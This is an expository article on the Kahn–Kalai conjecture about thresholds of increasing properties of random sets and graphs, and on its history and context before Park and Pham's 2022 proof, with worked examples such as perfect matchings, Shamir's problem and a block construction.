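# The Kahn–Kalai conjecture and its proof by Park and Pham

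## Thresholds in random structures and how they were estimated before 2006

The Kahn–Kalai conjecture is a statement in probabilistic combinatorics, which studies random graphs, random families of sets and other random finite structures. As a density parameter p rises, the probability that such a structure has a given property tends to stay close to 0, then climb to nearly 1 over a fairly short range of p. In 2006 Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai conjectured that a calculation with expected numbers always finds this range to within a logarithmic factor, and in 2022 Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham proved the conjecture. Before that, mathematicians located these ranges one property at a time, which took a few lines for some properties and decades of work for others.

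### Random graphs, random subsets and p_c

The standard example is the random graph G(n,p), which has n vertices and an edge between each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs independently with probability p. A vertex then has (n−1)p neighbours on average. Several figures below use this average degree, which is often easier to picture than p. Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the evolution of random graphs*, began the systematic study of random graphs with a close relative of G(n,p), in which edges arrive one after another in random order. They offered this model as a rather simplified picture of how a railway, road or electricity network grows.

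The basic theory applies to any finite set X, not only to graphs. A p-random subset of X includes each element independently with probability p. The random graph G(n,p) is the case where X is the set of all pairs of vertices. A property is a family F of subsets of X, and it is increasing if adding elements to a member of F always gives another member of F. For graphs, containing a triangle and being connected are increasing properties because adding edges cannot destroy them, but having an even number of edges is not an increasing property.

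If an increasing family F is neither empty nor the family of all subsets of X, the probability that a p-random subset belongs to F is a polynomial in p that increases strictly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. It therefore equals 1/2 at exactly one value of p, which is called the threshold of F and written p_c.

For example, on three vertices, X consists of the three possible edges, and the graph is connected when at least two of them are present. This happens with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³, which equals 1/2 at p = 1/2, so p_c = 0.5. A triangle needs all three edges, so p³ = 1/2 and p_c ≈ 0.79. The graph has at least one edge with probability 1 − (1−p)³, which equals 1/2 at p_c ≈ 0.21. A minimal element of F is a member of F that has no proper subset in F. In this example, the minimal elements of connectedness are the two-edge paths.

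The threshold usually shrinks as n grows, and for large n an older, looser definition is common. A function p₀(n) is a threshold in the sense of Erdős and Rényi if the probability of the property tends to 0 whenever p/p₀ → 0 and to 1 whenever p/p₀ → ∞. This definition determines p₀ only up to a constant factor. Erdős and Rényi found such functions for many graph properties. In *Threshold functions* (1987), Bollobás and Thomason proved that every non-trivial increasing property has one, and p_c is always such a function.

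Their proof used a theorem of Kruskal and Katona on families of sets, but Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, gives a modern one that fits in a paragraph. Take K independent p-random subsets of X and form their union. An element misses the union with probability (1−p)^K, which is at least 1 − Kp, so the union is no denser than a Kp-random subset. If the union lacks an increasing property, each of the K pieces lacks it too. Hence

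P(a Kp-random subset lacks F) ≤ P(a p-random subset lacks F)^K.

When p = p_c, the inequality implies that at K times the threshold the property fails with probability at most 2^(−K), which is less than one in a thousand for K = 10. When p = p_c/K, the left side is 1/2, so at 1/K times the threshold the property holds with probability at most 1 − 2^(−1/K), about 7% for K = 10. Bollobás and Thomason had obtained the same two expressions for random subsets of a fixed size.

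### How narrow, and where

Every increasing property therefore makes its transition within a bounded factor of p_c. This leaves the questions of how narrow the transition is and where it lies, which Zhao treats separately in the lecture notes *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*.

A threshold is sharp if the transition window is much narrower than p_c itself. Connectedness of G(n,p) has a sharp threshold, since p_c is close to (log n)/n and the probability rises from 1% to 99% over an interval of length about 6/n. Here and below, log means the natural logarithm. The probability of containing a triangle rises from 1% to 99% as p goes from about 0.4/n to 3/n, with p_c about 1.6/n. This window does not narrow relative to p_c as n grows, so the threshold is coarse.

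Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, proved that the threshold window of any increasing graph property has length at most of order 1/log n. "Sharp" in the title means that the window's absolute length tends to zero as n grows. When p_c is itself of order 1/n, as for triangles, the result gives no useful bound on the ratio of the window's length to p_c.

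Zhao points out that some theorems prove that a threshold is sharp, meaning that the change is abrupt, without determining the value of p at which it occurs. The Kahn–Kalai conjecture concerns only the threshold's location.

### The triangle, from below and from above

The oldest tool for locating a threshold is the first-moment bound. Let Y be the number of occurrences of something, say of triangles in G(n,p). Since Y is a whole number, it is at least 1 whenever it is not 0, and so

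P(Y ≥ 1) ≤ E[Y],

where E[Y] is the expected number. The bound is useful because expected numbers are easy to compute: expectations add up whether or not the events in question depend on one another. There are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples of vertices, and each forms a triangle with probability p³, so E[Y] is about (np)³/6. If np tends to 0, this tends to 0 and triangles are absent with probability tending to 1. The bound also constrains p_c directly. At p_c the probability of a triangle is 1/2, so the expected number must be at least 1/2. That gives (np_c)³ ≥ 3, or p_c ≥ 1.44/n for large n.

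A large expected number of triangles does not prove that a triangle is likely to appear. Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, compares this to a lottery with a prize of 10^1000 dollars and a winning chance of 10^(−100). The expected payout is enormous, but a ticket will almost certainly lose. To prove that triangles are likely to appear, one has to rule out that the average comes from a few rare graphs with a huge number of them.

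The second-moment method does this by bounding the variance of Y. Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(Y = 0) ≤ Var(Y)/(E[Y])²,

because Y = 0 means that Y lies a full E[Y] away from its mean. The variance is a sum over ordered pairs of triples. Each pair contributes the probability that both are triangles, minus the product of the two separate probabilities.

- Two triples with at most one common vertex involve different edges, so they are independent and contribute nothing.
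- A triple paired with itself contributes at most p³, and there are about n³/6 of these.
- Two triples with exactly two common vertices share an edge. Together they need five edges and not six, so such a pair contributes at most p⁵, and there are about n⁴/2 of these pairs.

Dividing the total by the square of (np)³/6 gives

P(no triangle) ≤ 6/(np)³ + 18/(n²p).

If np tends to infinity, both terms of the bound tend to 0, so 1/n is a threshold in the Erdős–Rényi sense. For large n, the second term is negligible near the threshold, and the bound drops below 1/2 once np exceeds 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.29. Hence p_c lies between 1.44/n and 2.29/n.

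The exact constant is also known. When np tends to a constant c, the distribution of the number of triangles approaches a Poisson distribution with mean c³/6. The probability of having no triangles therefore tends to e^(−c³/6), which equals 1/2 at c ≈ 1.61. On a thousand vertices, that corresponds to roughly 800 edges. Splitting the same vertices into two equal halves and joining every vertex in one half to every vertex in the other gives 250,000 edges without a single triangle. Erdős and Rényi themselves compared what is probable at a given number of edges with what is compulsory.

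### Why every subgraph has to be counted

The same calculation gives a candidate threshold for any fixed graph H. If H has v vertices and e edges, a copy of H could appear in on the order of n^v places in G(n,p), and it appears in each with probability p^e. The expected number of copies is therefore of order n^v p^e, which goes from near zero to very large as p passes n^(−v/e). Erdős and Rényi proved that this is a threshold when H is balanced, meaning that no subgraph of H has a higher average degree than H. Triangles, longer cycles, trees and complete graphs are all balanced.

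Without that condition the candidate can be wrong. Take K4, the complete graph on four vertices, and attach one extra edge that leads to a fifth vertex. This graph H has five vertices and seven edges, so the candidate is n^(−5/7). Let n = 10^6 and p = 9×10^-5. To place a copy of H, choose four vertices for the K4, choose which of them carries the extra edge, and choose where that edge ends. This makes about (n⁴/24) × 4 × n = n⁵/6 possibilities, and the expected number of copies is

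n⁵p⁷/6 = (10^30 × 4.78×10^-29)/6 ≈ 8.

The expected number of copies of K4 alone is

n⁴p⁶/24 = (10^24 × 5.31×10^-25)/24 ≈ 0.022.

By the first-moment bound, G(n,p) contains a K4 with probability at most 2.2%. Since H is a K4 with an extra edge, a typical graph has no copy of H, although the average number of copies is eight. The average comes from the roughly one graph in 45 that contains a K4. Such a K4 has about 4np = 360 edges leading out of it, and each makes a separate copy of H. The true threshold for H is of order n^(−2/3), the same as for K4. At n = 10^6 this is 1×10^-4, compared with 5.2×10^-5 for the candidate n^(−5/7).

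The variance explains this failure. Relative to (E[Y])², and up to constant factors, pairs of copies of H that overlap in a subgraph J with at least one edge contribute 1/E[number of copies of J] to the variance. In the triangle calculation, J was either the whole triangle or a single edge, which gave the two terms there. For the graph at hand, J = K4 gives a term of about 1/0.022, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound. If every subgraph of H with at least one edge has a large expected count, all the terms are small and H appears with probability close to 1.

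*Threshold functions for small subgraphs* (Bollobás, 1981) proves that, for any fixed graph H, n^(−1/m) is a threshold for containing H, where m is the largest ratio of edges to vertices among the subgraphs of H. If H is K4 with one extra edge to a fifth vertex, then m = 6/4, which comes from K4, while H as a whole has a ratio of only 7/5. For fixed graphs, then, the order of magnitude of the threshold can be found by working out how large p must be for each subgraph of H to be expected to appear, and taking the largest of these values.

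### Perfect matchings, where counting gives too low a value

"Fixed" is an essential word in that theorem, because many of the interesting structures grow with n. A perfect matching is a set of edges that meets every vertex exactly once, so n must be even and the matching has n/2 edges. To count the possible ones, write the n vertices in a row and pair off neighbours. This produces each matching 2^(n/2) (n/2)! times. The number of possible matchings is therefore n!/(2^(n/2) (n/2)!), which by Stirling's formula is close to √2 (n/e)^(n/2). Each is present in G(n,p) with probability p^(n/2), and so

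E[number of perfect matchings] ≈ √2 (np/e)^(n/2).

The exponent n/2 makes this expression jump from nearly zero to very large as np passes e ≈ 2.718. It equals 1/2 at np = e × 8^(−1/n), which is an average degree of about 2.7 for both n = 1,000 and n = 10^6. Looking at subgraphs corrected the previous example but does not help here, because at this density every smaller matching has a higher expected count than a perfect one.

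Yet G(n,p) has no perfect matching at average degree 2.7, because some vertices have no edges. A given vertex is isolated with probability (1−p)^(n−1), roughly e^(−np), so the expected number of isolated vertices is about n e^(−np). With a thousand vertices and average degree 2.7, that is about 67, and a single isolated vertex is enough to prevent a perfect matching.

Isolated vertices disappear only when n e^(−np) becomes small, that is, when np passes log n. If p = (log n + c)/n with c constant, their number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean e^(−c), and the probability that there are none tends to e^(−e^(−c)). This limit is 1/2 when e^(−c) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, which gives c ≈ 0.37 and an average degree of about log n + 0.37.

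| n | Average degree at which the expected number of matchings is 1/2 | Isolated vertices expected there | log n | Average degree at which isolated vertices are absent with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 66 | 6.91 | 7.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 66,000 | 13.82 | 14.2 |

The last column gives the actual thresholds for perfect matchings, not just lower bounds, because Erdős and Rényi proved in 1966 that the limit e^(−e^(−c)) also holds for perfect matchings. A stronger result is that if random edges are added one at a time to an empty graph, then with probability tending to 1, the edge that removes the last isolated vertex also completes a perfect matching. *Large-scale structures in random graphs* (Böttcher, 2017) credits this "hitting time" result to Bollobás and Thomason.

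For average degrees between the values in the two columns, the expected count is badly misleading. At n = 1,000 and average degree 5, the expected number of perfect matchings exceeds 10^132. But the expected number of isolated vertices is about 6.7, so the chance of having none, which a perfect matching requires, is only about one in a thousand. The discrepancy grows with n, because the counting estimate of the threshold stays at average degree e while the true threshold grows like log n.

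Park relates the extra logarithm to the coupon collector's problem. If each box of cereal contains a random one of n different coupons, someone who wants them all has to buy about n log n boxes, because the last few coupons take so long to find. Here the vertices are the coupons, and each new edge gives two of them.

The second-moment method does not give the upper bound either. Two random perfect matchings share about half an edge on average, and each shared edge multiplies the probability that both are present by 1/p. If Y is the number of perfect matchings, Var(Y)/(E[Y])² is therefore at least about (1/p − 1)/2. At n = 1,000 and average degree 10, well above the threshold, this is about 50, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound on the probability that there is no perfect matching. Its bound can be below 1 only when p exceeds about 1/3.

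Hamilton cycles, which visit every vertex once and return to the start, behave similarly. Their expected number also becomes large around np = e, but each vertex needs at least two edges, so np must again reach about log n. Finding this threshold was one of the big open questions about random graphs in the 1960s, and Pósa answered it in 1976. In *Thresholds and expectation thresholds*, Kahn and Kalai (2006) cite matchings and Hamilton cycles as the well-known cases in which the estimate from expected counts is 1/n but the actual threshold is (log n)/n.

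The log n correction also came from an expected number, in this case the expected number of times an obstacle occurs. Researchers first had to guess which obstacle mattered, then prove that no other did, using an argument devised for that particular problem.

### Shamir's problem

The difficulty of that second step became clear when mathematicians replaced pairs by triples. A k-uniform hypergraph has edges that are sets of k vertices, so the case k = 2 is an ordinary graph. In the random version, each k-set is an edge with probability p, independently of the others. A perfect matching is a collection of edges that covers every vertex exactly once. For k = 3, if the vertices are people and the edges are trios willing to work together, a perfect matching divides everybody into such trios. The problem is to find the p at which a perfect matching becomes likely.

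Kahn (2019) tells the history in *Asymptotics for Shamir's Problem*. Erdős heard the question from Eli Shamir in 1979 and published it soon afterwards. He wrote that one can usually guess the answer to problems about random hypergraphs almost at once, but "Here we have no idea". Schmidt and Shamir, who published the first results, offered no guess about the threshold either. This seems odd today, since the analogy with graphs suggests an answer. A vertex lies in about n^(k−1)/(k−1)! possible edges, so isolated vertices disappear when p is of order n^(−k+1) log n, and one may hope that they are the only obstacle. According to Kahn, that guess first appeared in print in a 1996 paper by Cooper, Frieze, Molloy and Reed.

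Tutte's theorem describes exactly which ordinary graphs lack a perfect matching, which gives a definite list of obstacles to check. There is no such description for triples, and deciding whether a given hypergraph has a perfect matching is NP-complete, so progress was slow. When Kahn and Kalai surveyed the problem in 2006, the best published upper bound on the threshold was Kim's, of order n^(−α) with α = k − 1 − 1/(5 + 2(k−1)). This exponent is 17/9 for triples, while the conjectured exponent was 2. Anders Johansson had announced the right exponent, but not the logarithmic factor, in a 2005 lecture.

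Ruciński raised the related problem of when a random graph contains a triangle factor, a set of triangles that covers every vertex exactly once. Each vertex lies in about n²p³/2 triangles on average, and this number has to be of order log n for every vertex to lie in at least one. This suggests a threshold of order n^(−2/3) (log n)^(1/3). Upper bounds again approached the suggested threshold gradually. The exponent of n was −1/2 in Ruciński's bound (with a logarithmic factor), −3/5 in Krivelevich's, and −11/18 in Kim's.

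Johansson, Kahn and Vu (2008), in *Factors in random graphs*, settled both. The threshold for perfect matchings in random k-uniform hypergraphs is of order n^(−k+1) log n, and the threshold for triangle factors is of order n^(−2/3) (log n)^(1/3). The theorem covers factors made of any strictly balanced graph, a class that includes all cycles and complete graphs. ("Strictly balanced" here means that the ratio of edges to vertices minus one is smaller for every proper subgraph with at least two vertices than for the whole graph.)

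Their proof starts with the complete hypergraph, whose number of perfect matchings is known exactly, and deletes edges in random order until only the desired number is left. Let ξ_i be the fraction of the surviving perfect matchings that the i-th deletion destroys. The number of matchings after t deletions is then the original number times (1−ξ_1)(1−ξ_2)···(1−ξ_t). Every perfect matching has n/k edges, and each deleted edge is chosen uniformly at random from those still present. So, whatever the earlier deletions were, the expected value of ξ_i is n/k divided by the number of edges present just before the i-th deletion. If each ξ_i equalled its expected value, the process would end with about as many perfect matchings as the first-moment calculation predicts.

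It remains to show that the deviations do not accumulate. The sum of the differences between ξ_i and its mean is a martingale, a process whose next step is zero on average, and standard inequalities bound how far a martingale moves from its starting point when no single step is large. A step can be large only if some edge belongs to far more of the surviving matchings than an average edge does. The core of the paper is an argument that rules this out using entropy, a measure of how evenly a random choice is spread over its possibilities.

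At the end, the number of matchings is within a factor e^(O(n)) of its expected value. When p = C n^(−k+1) log n, the expected number is the (n/k)th power of a large multiple of log n. This outgrows any factor of the form e^(O(n)), so many matchings remain.

Eleven years later Kahn reduced the loss to e^(o(n)) and obtained the right constant, showing that (1+ε)(n/k) log n random edges suffice for every ε > 0. He had thought it was probably hopeless to prove a hitting-time theorem, which says that a perfect matching appears as soon as an edge covers the last isolated vertex, but *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem* (2020) proved one. Riordan and Heckel found the exact constants for factors made of complete graphs by transferring Kahn's results from hypergraphs to graphs. Burghart, Heckel and colleagues extended this to all strictly balanced graphs in *Sharp Thresholds for Factors in Random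 Graphs* (2024).

These statements are about n tending to infinity, and for hypergraphs n may have to be very large before they apply. According to Kahn's formula, the expected number of perfect matchings becomes large when the average number of edges at a vertex passes e^(k−1). For triples (k = 3) this value is 7.4, but with a million vertices, isolated vertices raise the threshold to about 14.2, as they do for graphs. For sets of five (k = 5) it is about 55, and log n does not reach 55 until n exceeds 10^23. Up to that size, the expected number of perfect matchings gives a better lower bound on the threshold than isolated vertices do.

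This work took almost thirty years for a single family of properties, and the 2008 proof depends on special features of factors and matchings. In 2006, while the problem was still open, Kahn and Kalai observed that the expected-count estimate for Shamir's problem is easy to compute and gives n^(−k+1). A general theorem that thresholds never exceed such estimates by more than a factor of order log n would immediately give the answer.

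## What Kahn and Kalai conjectured in 2006

A theorem of this kind needs a definition of "the estimate from expected counts" that applies to every increasing family, including those unrelated to graphs. The definition must also work for K4 with an extra edge, where counting copies of the whole graph gives too low a value and counting copies of K4 gives the right one. Kahn and Kalai met both requirements by allowing any collection of sets to be counted, provided that at least one of them is present whenever the property holds. Their estimate is the highest value that any such collection gives.

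### Covers, cost and q

Let F be an increasing family of subsets of X. A cover of F is a collection G of subsets of X such that every member of F contains at least one set in G. The cost of G at p is

Σ p^|S|, summed over all sets S in G.

Since p^|S| is the probability that a p-random subset contains S, the cost is the expected number of sets in G that a p-random subset contains. For example, the triangles on n vertices cover the property of containing a triangle, and their cost is the expected number of triangles. The quantity q is the largest p at which F has a cover of cost at most 1/2.

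The proof that q ≤ p_c takes two lines. If a p-random subset R belongs to F, it contains some set in G, and so

P(R belongs to F) ≤ Σ P(R contains S) = Σ p^|S|.

A collection G covers an increasing family F if every set in F contains a member of G. The probability that a p-random set belongs to F is then at most the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in G. When p equals the expectation threshold q, some cover makes this sum at most 1/2, so the probability is also at most 1/2. The probability exceeds 1/2 as soon as p is greater than the threshold p_c, so q ≤ p_c.

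The three-vertex graph is small enough to go through every cover. Call its possible edges a, b and c. The graph is connected when it has at least two of them, so a cover has to deal with the pairs {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c}. There are three sensible ways to do this, up to renaming the edges:

- List all three pairs. The cost is 3p², which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.408.
- List {a}, which takes care of two pairs, and {b,c} for the third. The cost is p + p², which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.366.
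- List {a} and {b}. The cost is 2p, which reaches 1/2 at p = 0.25.

Any other cover either contains one of these or uses the empty set, which lies in every set but contributes p⁰ = 1 to the sum. So q ≈ 0.408 for connectedness, while p_c = 0.5. For the property of having at least one edge, the cover must list all three single edges, which gives q = 1/6 ≈ 0.17 against p_c ≈ 0.21. For the triangle, q and p_c are equal because only one set needs covering, and its term p³ is exactly the probability of the property.

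### Why any cover will do, and what q is the best of

The two-line proof works for any cover G, so anyone who wants a lower bound on p_c may pick the cover that gives the highest value. For example, every graph that contains K4 with an extra edge also contains a K4, so the copies of the whole graph form one cover of the property and the copies of K4 form another. On a million vertices, the first has cost n⁵p⁷/6, which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 6.1×10^-5. The second has cost n⁴p⁶/24, which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 1.5×10^-4. Both values are lower bounds on p_c, and the second is about 2.5 times as high. Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman (2013), in *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms*, call the extra edge in this example a red herring.

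Filmus (2022), in *Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, puts the same idea in terms of weaker properties. One counts the minimal elements of a larger increasing family that contains F, instead of those of F itself. For example, "contains a K4" is weaker than "contains a K4 with an extra edge", and its minimal elements happen to be rarer on average.

A cover can also mix sets of different sizes, as {a} and {b,c} did, and can treat vertices differently. Every perfect matching has an edge at vertex 1, so the n−1 possible edges there cover the property of having a perfect matching. This cover is poor because the sum of p^|S| over its sets S reaches 1/2 at about p = 1/(2n), whereas for the cover made of all perfect matchings it does so at about 2.7/n. But the cover at vertex 1 is still valid, and the freedom to use such uneven covers matters below.

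The sense in which q is the best possible comes from the general form of the first-moment bound, which *Some results on fractional vs. expectation thresholds* (2023) sets out. To bound p_c from below, look for a random variable Y ≥ 0 that is at least 1 whenever the property holds. The probability of the property is then at most E[Y]. Suppose that Y is a plain count, meaning the number of sets from some fixed list that the random subset contains. The requirement that Y be at least 1 whenever the property holds is then word for word the definition of a cover. So q is the highest lower bound that any plain count can give. (Counts in which the sets carry weights can do better, and they lead to the fractional expectation threshold q_f, which lies between q and p_c.)

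The lower bound of order (log n)/n for perfect matchings is consistent with the smaller value of q because it comes from isolated vertices, which are obstacles to a matching rather than parts of one. Proving that an isolated vertex is likely to exist also usually takes a variance calculation, not just an expected count.

One cover is enough to prove a lower bound on q, but proving an upper bound requires ruling out every cover. Perkins writes q as an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each subset of X. For graphs on ten vertices, X has 45 elements, so the problem has 2^45 variables, about 35 trillion. An upper bound on p_c in terms of q is useful only if one can bound q from above, so applications need an argument that rules out all covers at once. The block example below has a very short argument of this kind.

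### The main conjecture

In the form that Park and Pham (2022), in *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*, established, the main conjecture is that there is a constant K such that, for every finite set X and every increasing family F other than the empty family and the family of all subsets,

p_c ≤ K q log ℓ.

Here K is a universal constant, so the same value must work for all sets X and all families F. The symbols p_c and q are defined as above, and ℓ is the size of the largest minimal element of F. If that size is 1, one sets ℓ = 2, since log 1 = 0 would make the inequality false. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes K.

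Since q ≤ p_c always holds, the conjecture confines the threshold to the interval from q to K q log ℓ. For a fixed graph H, ℓ is the number of edges of H, which does not grow with n, so the conjecture puts the threshold within a constant factor of q. As Park points out, this recovers Bollobás's theorem on fixed graphs. For perfect matchings, ℓ = n/2 and q is of order 1/n, so the upper end is of order (log n)/n, which is the true order of the threshold. For triangle factors, the upper end is of order n^(−2/3) log n, while the true threshold is of order n^(−2/3) (log n)^(1/3). Kahn and Kalai conceded that their conjecture is "a little off" in this case, although in 2006 it would have been far better than any published bound.

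### log |X| or log ℓ?

Conjecture 1 in Kahn and Kalai's 2006 paper is p_c ≤ K q log |X|, where |X| is the number of elements in the ground set. The factor is log |X|, not log ℓ. Later papers blur this distinction. Park and Pham present the log ℓ version as a conjecture of Kahn and Kalai that Michel Talagrand reiterated, and Filmus attributes it to the 2007 journal version alone.

Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, give a more exact account, which agrees with the 2006 original. They state Conjecture 1 with log |X| and then describe two conjectures from a 2010 paper by Talagrand. The first replaces q by q_f and keeps log |X|, and the second also replaces |X| by ℓ. So the change from |X| to ℓ is Talagrand's, and by this account he made it to the weighted version of the conjecture. Since ℓ is never larger than |X| and q is never larger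 than q_f, the inequality with q and log ℓ implies the 2006 conjecture and both of Talagrand's.

The change makes little difference for perfect matchings. On a million vertices, log ℓ is 13.1 and log |X| is 26.9, and K can absorb the factor of about two between them. For triangles on the same vertices, log ℓ = log 3 ≈ 1.1, while log |X| is still 26.9 and grows with n. The 2006 form would therefore leave a logarithmic gap for triangles where none exists.

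The condition that a cover has cost at most 1/2 appears in two earlier papers by Talagrand, one of them from 1995, and Kahn and Kalai thank Talagrand for pointing these papers out. The 1995 paper also compares thresholds with this trivial lower bound in certain situations that come from geometry, where the hope was that the two agree up to a constant factor.

### The conjecture about graphs, which came first

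Kahn and Kalai did not start from arbitrary families. Their starting point was what the paper lists as Conjecture 2, which concerns the property that G(n,p) contains a copy of a given graph H. For fixed H, Bollobás had shown that the threshold lies where every subgraph of H has an expected count of at least a constant. That recipe still makes sense if H grows with n. So let p_E(H) be the smallest p at which every subgraph of H with at least one edge has expected count at least 1/2 in G(n,p). The second conjecture is that, for a universal constant K,

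p_c(H) ≤ K p_E(H) log v_H,

where v_H is the number of vertices of H. For perfect matchings and Hamilton cycles, Bollobás's recipe is too low by a factor of order log n, and the conjecture is that nothing worse ever happens. Another motive was work by Friedgut, Kahn and Wigderson on randomised algorithms that determine whether a graph has a given property, though Kahn and Kalai were unsure how far that connection goes.

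The 2006 definition of p_E requires an expected count of at least 1. *On the "Second" Kahn-Kalai Conjecture* (Dubroff, Kahn and Park, 2025) uses 1/2 instead. The difference is not essential, but it makes p_E a lower bound on p_c without a correction factor.

Where it applies, the second conjecture is stronger than the first. To see why, take any p below p_E(H). By definition some subgraph J of H then has expected count below 1/2. Every graph that contains H contains J, so the copies of J form a cover, and its cost at p is below 1/2. Hence q is at least p, and since this holds for every p below p_E,

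p_E ≤ q ≤ p_c.

p_E is defined like q, except that the only covers allowed are those consisting of all copies of one subgraph of H. Since p_E is the smaller quantity, an upper bound on p_c in terms of p_E is the stronger claim. The two logarithms make no real difference, because for a graph with no isolated vertices and at least two edges, the logarithms of the numbers of vertices and edges are within a factor of two of each other. The second conjecture would also be easier to use, because finding p_E involves only the subgraphs of H, while q involves all covers, including asymmetric ones such as the edges at vertex 1.

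Kahn and Kalai asked whether q is always at most a constant times p_E, which would mean that lopsided covers never help much. If this bound holds, the first conjecture implies the second. More generally, they asked, for any family with symmetries, how much one loses by requiring the cover to have the same symmetries. They could not rule out that the loss is always at most a constant factor.

The proof of the first conjecture did not settle the second. In a comment on *Amazing*, a blog post he wrote when the proof appeared, Kalai (2022) said that proving the second conjecture is essentially the same as constructing a low-weight cover that is symmetric under permutations of the vertices. Park and Pham's proof does not produce such a cover. In 2025 Dubroff and colleagues came within a factor of order log² n of the second conjecture.

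The terminology is somewhat confusing because of the order in which the two conjectures arose. The 2006 paper uses "expectation threshold" for p_E and gives q no name. In 2017, Böttcher still used the term for p_E and called the graph version the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. In 2019, Frankston and colleagues called q the expectation threshold, noting that the 2006 paper used the term differently, and most authors have followed them. Dubroff and colleagues suggest "graphic expectation threshold" for p_E. In papers from before 2019, "the expectation threshold" may mean p_E rather than q.

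### Why the logarithm has to stay

Perfect matchings show that one cannot drop the logarithm, but there is a simpler example that needs no graph theory. Let X consist of 1,000 disjoint blocks of 100 elements each, and let F be the family of subsets of X that contain at least one element of every block.

**The threshold.** A p-random subset misses a given block with probability (1−p)^100. The blocks are independent, so it hits all of them with probability

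(1 − (1−p)^100)^1000.

This equals 1/2 when (1−p)^100 = 1 − 2^(−1/1000) ≈ 0.000693. Taking logarithms gives 100 log(1−p) ≈ −7.27, and hence p_c ≈ 0.070.

Every member of F contains an element of the first block, so the block's 100 one-element subsets form a cover. The sum of p^|S| over the sets S in this cover is 100p, which equals 1/2 at p = 0.005, so q is at least 0.005.

**An upper bound on q.** Now one has to rule out all covers. Choose one element from each block, uniformly and independently, and let T be the resulting set of 1,000 elements. T always belongs to F, so for any cover G, it always contains some set in G. On the other hand, T contains a fixed set S with probability at most (1/100)^|S|: this is the exact probability if S has at most one element in each block, and otherwise the probability is 0. Adding up over the cover gives

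1 ≤ Σ P(T contains S) ≤ Σ 0.01^|S|.

The right side is the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in G, evaluated at p = 0.01. This sum is therefore at least 1 for every cover G, so q is below 0.01.

A slightly more careful argument gives q exactly. The minimal elements of F are the 100^1000 sets with one element in each block. They form a cover, and the sum of p^|S| over them is (100p)^1000, which reaches 1/2 at p = 0.01 × 2^(−1/1000) ≈ 0.00999. No cover keeps this sum at or below 1/2 for a larger p. We can discard any S with two elements in the same block, since no minimal element contains it, and then every remaining S has at most 1,000 elements. The sum over the remaining sets is at least 1 at p = 0.01. Lowering p to 0.01t multiplies the term for S by t^|S|, which is at least t^1000, so the sum at 0.01t is at least t^1000, which is its value for the minimal elements.

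At p = q, the random subset has about one element per block on average, but about 366 of the 1,000 blocks are empty. For an even chance that no block is empty, the average has to rise to seven. This is a form of the coupon collector's problem. It is also a simplified version of the problem of isolated vertices in a random graph. There, the block for a vertex consists of the n−1 possible edges at that vertex, and, unlike here, each edge belongs to two blocks.

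The minimal elements have one element from each block, so ℓ is the number of blocks. Keeping the block size at 100 and varying the number of blocks gives:

| Number of blocks (= ℓ) | log ℓ | q | p_c | p_c/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.0093 | 0.027 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0100 | 0.070 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0100 | 0.132 | 13.2 |

In general, with m blocks of k elements, q is close to 1/k for large m, and p_c is close to (log m + 0.37)/k as long as that number is small. If both m and k grow, with k much larger than log m, the ratio p_c/q grows like log m, so no constant K satisfies p_c ≤ K q in every case.

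Kahn and Kalai include a version of this example under the heading "A little example". In their version, the dual of Ben-Or and Linial's "tribes" voting scheme, a proposal passes if it has at least one supporter in every tribe. Each tribe is a block of only about log |X| elements. Then p_c stays near a constant while q falls like 1/log |X|, so the gap is a factor of log |X| even though the threshold is not small. They knew of nothing similar for graphs. They conjectured (Conjecture 5) that if p_c(H) stays away from 0 and 1, then p_c(H) is at most a constant times p_E(H).

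This simple construction was also most of their evidence. They wrote that several of their conjectures rest, "to the extent they're based on anything", on the idea that the block example is about the worst case.

### Why the authors doubted it

Kahn and Kalai remarked that, given how much would follow from their main conjecture, it would "probably be more sensible to conjecture that it is *not* true". They added that it did not seem easy to disprove and that a counterexample would also be interesting. A *Quanta* article, excerpted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Elegant Six-Page Proof Reveals the Emergence of Random Structure*, reports that they did not believe the conjecture themselves. Kalai recalls that they tried hard to find a counterexample but kept finding stronger and more general forms that they could not disprove either.

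One reason to doubt the conjecture was that it implied so much. Shamir's problem was still open in 2006, as was Kahn's question from the 1990s about when a random graph contains a given spanning tree of bounded degree. For both, a short calculation gives q, and the conjecture then gives the order of magnitude of the threshold. Johansson, Kahn and Vu solved the first in 2008 and Montgomery later solved the second, both before the conjecture was proved. Frankston and colleagues describe the two proofs as difficult, specific to their problems and utterly unrelated to each other. One could reasonably have concluded that thresholds of this kind have no common explanation.

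The conjecture also applies to every non-trivial increasing family. Theorems about random graphs usually rely on all vertices playing the same role, but an arbitrary increasing family need not have this symmetry. A set of six elements, such as the possible edges between four vertices, already has 7,828,352 non-trivial increasing families, and very few of them correspond to properties anyone would study. The same constant K must work for all these families and for those on every larger X.

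The conjecture looks even bolder when the inequality is turned around. Suppose that a p-random subset has some increasing property with probability at most 1/2. This could happen for many reasons, such as isolated vertices, a subtle parity condition, or many small obstacles acting together. Under the conjecture, if the density is lowered by a factor K log ℓ, there is always a list of sets such that every set with the property contains at least one of them, and their probabilities of appearing in the random subset add up to at most 1/2. Every unlikely increasing property would therefore have an elementary proof that it is unlikely, though only at a density lower by a logarithmic factor. To refute the conjecture, someone only had to construct families, of any kind, for which the required factor grows faster than log ℓ.

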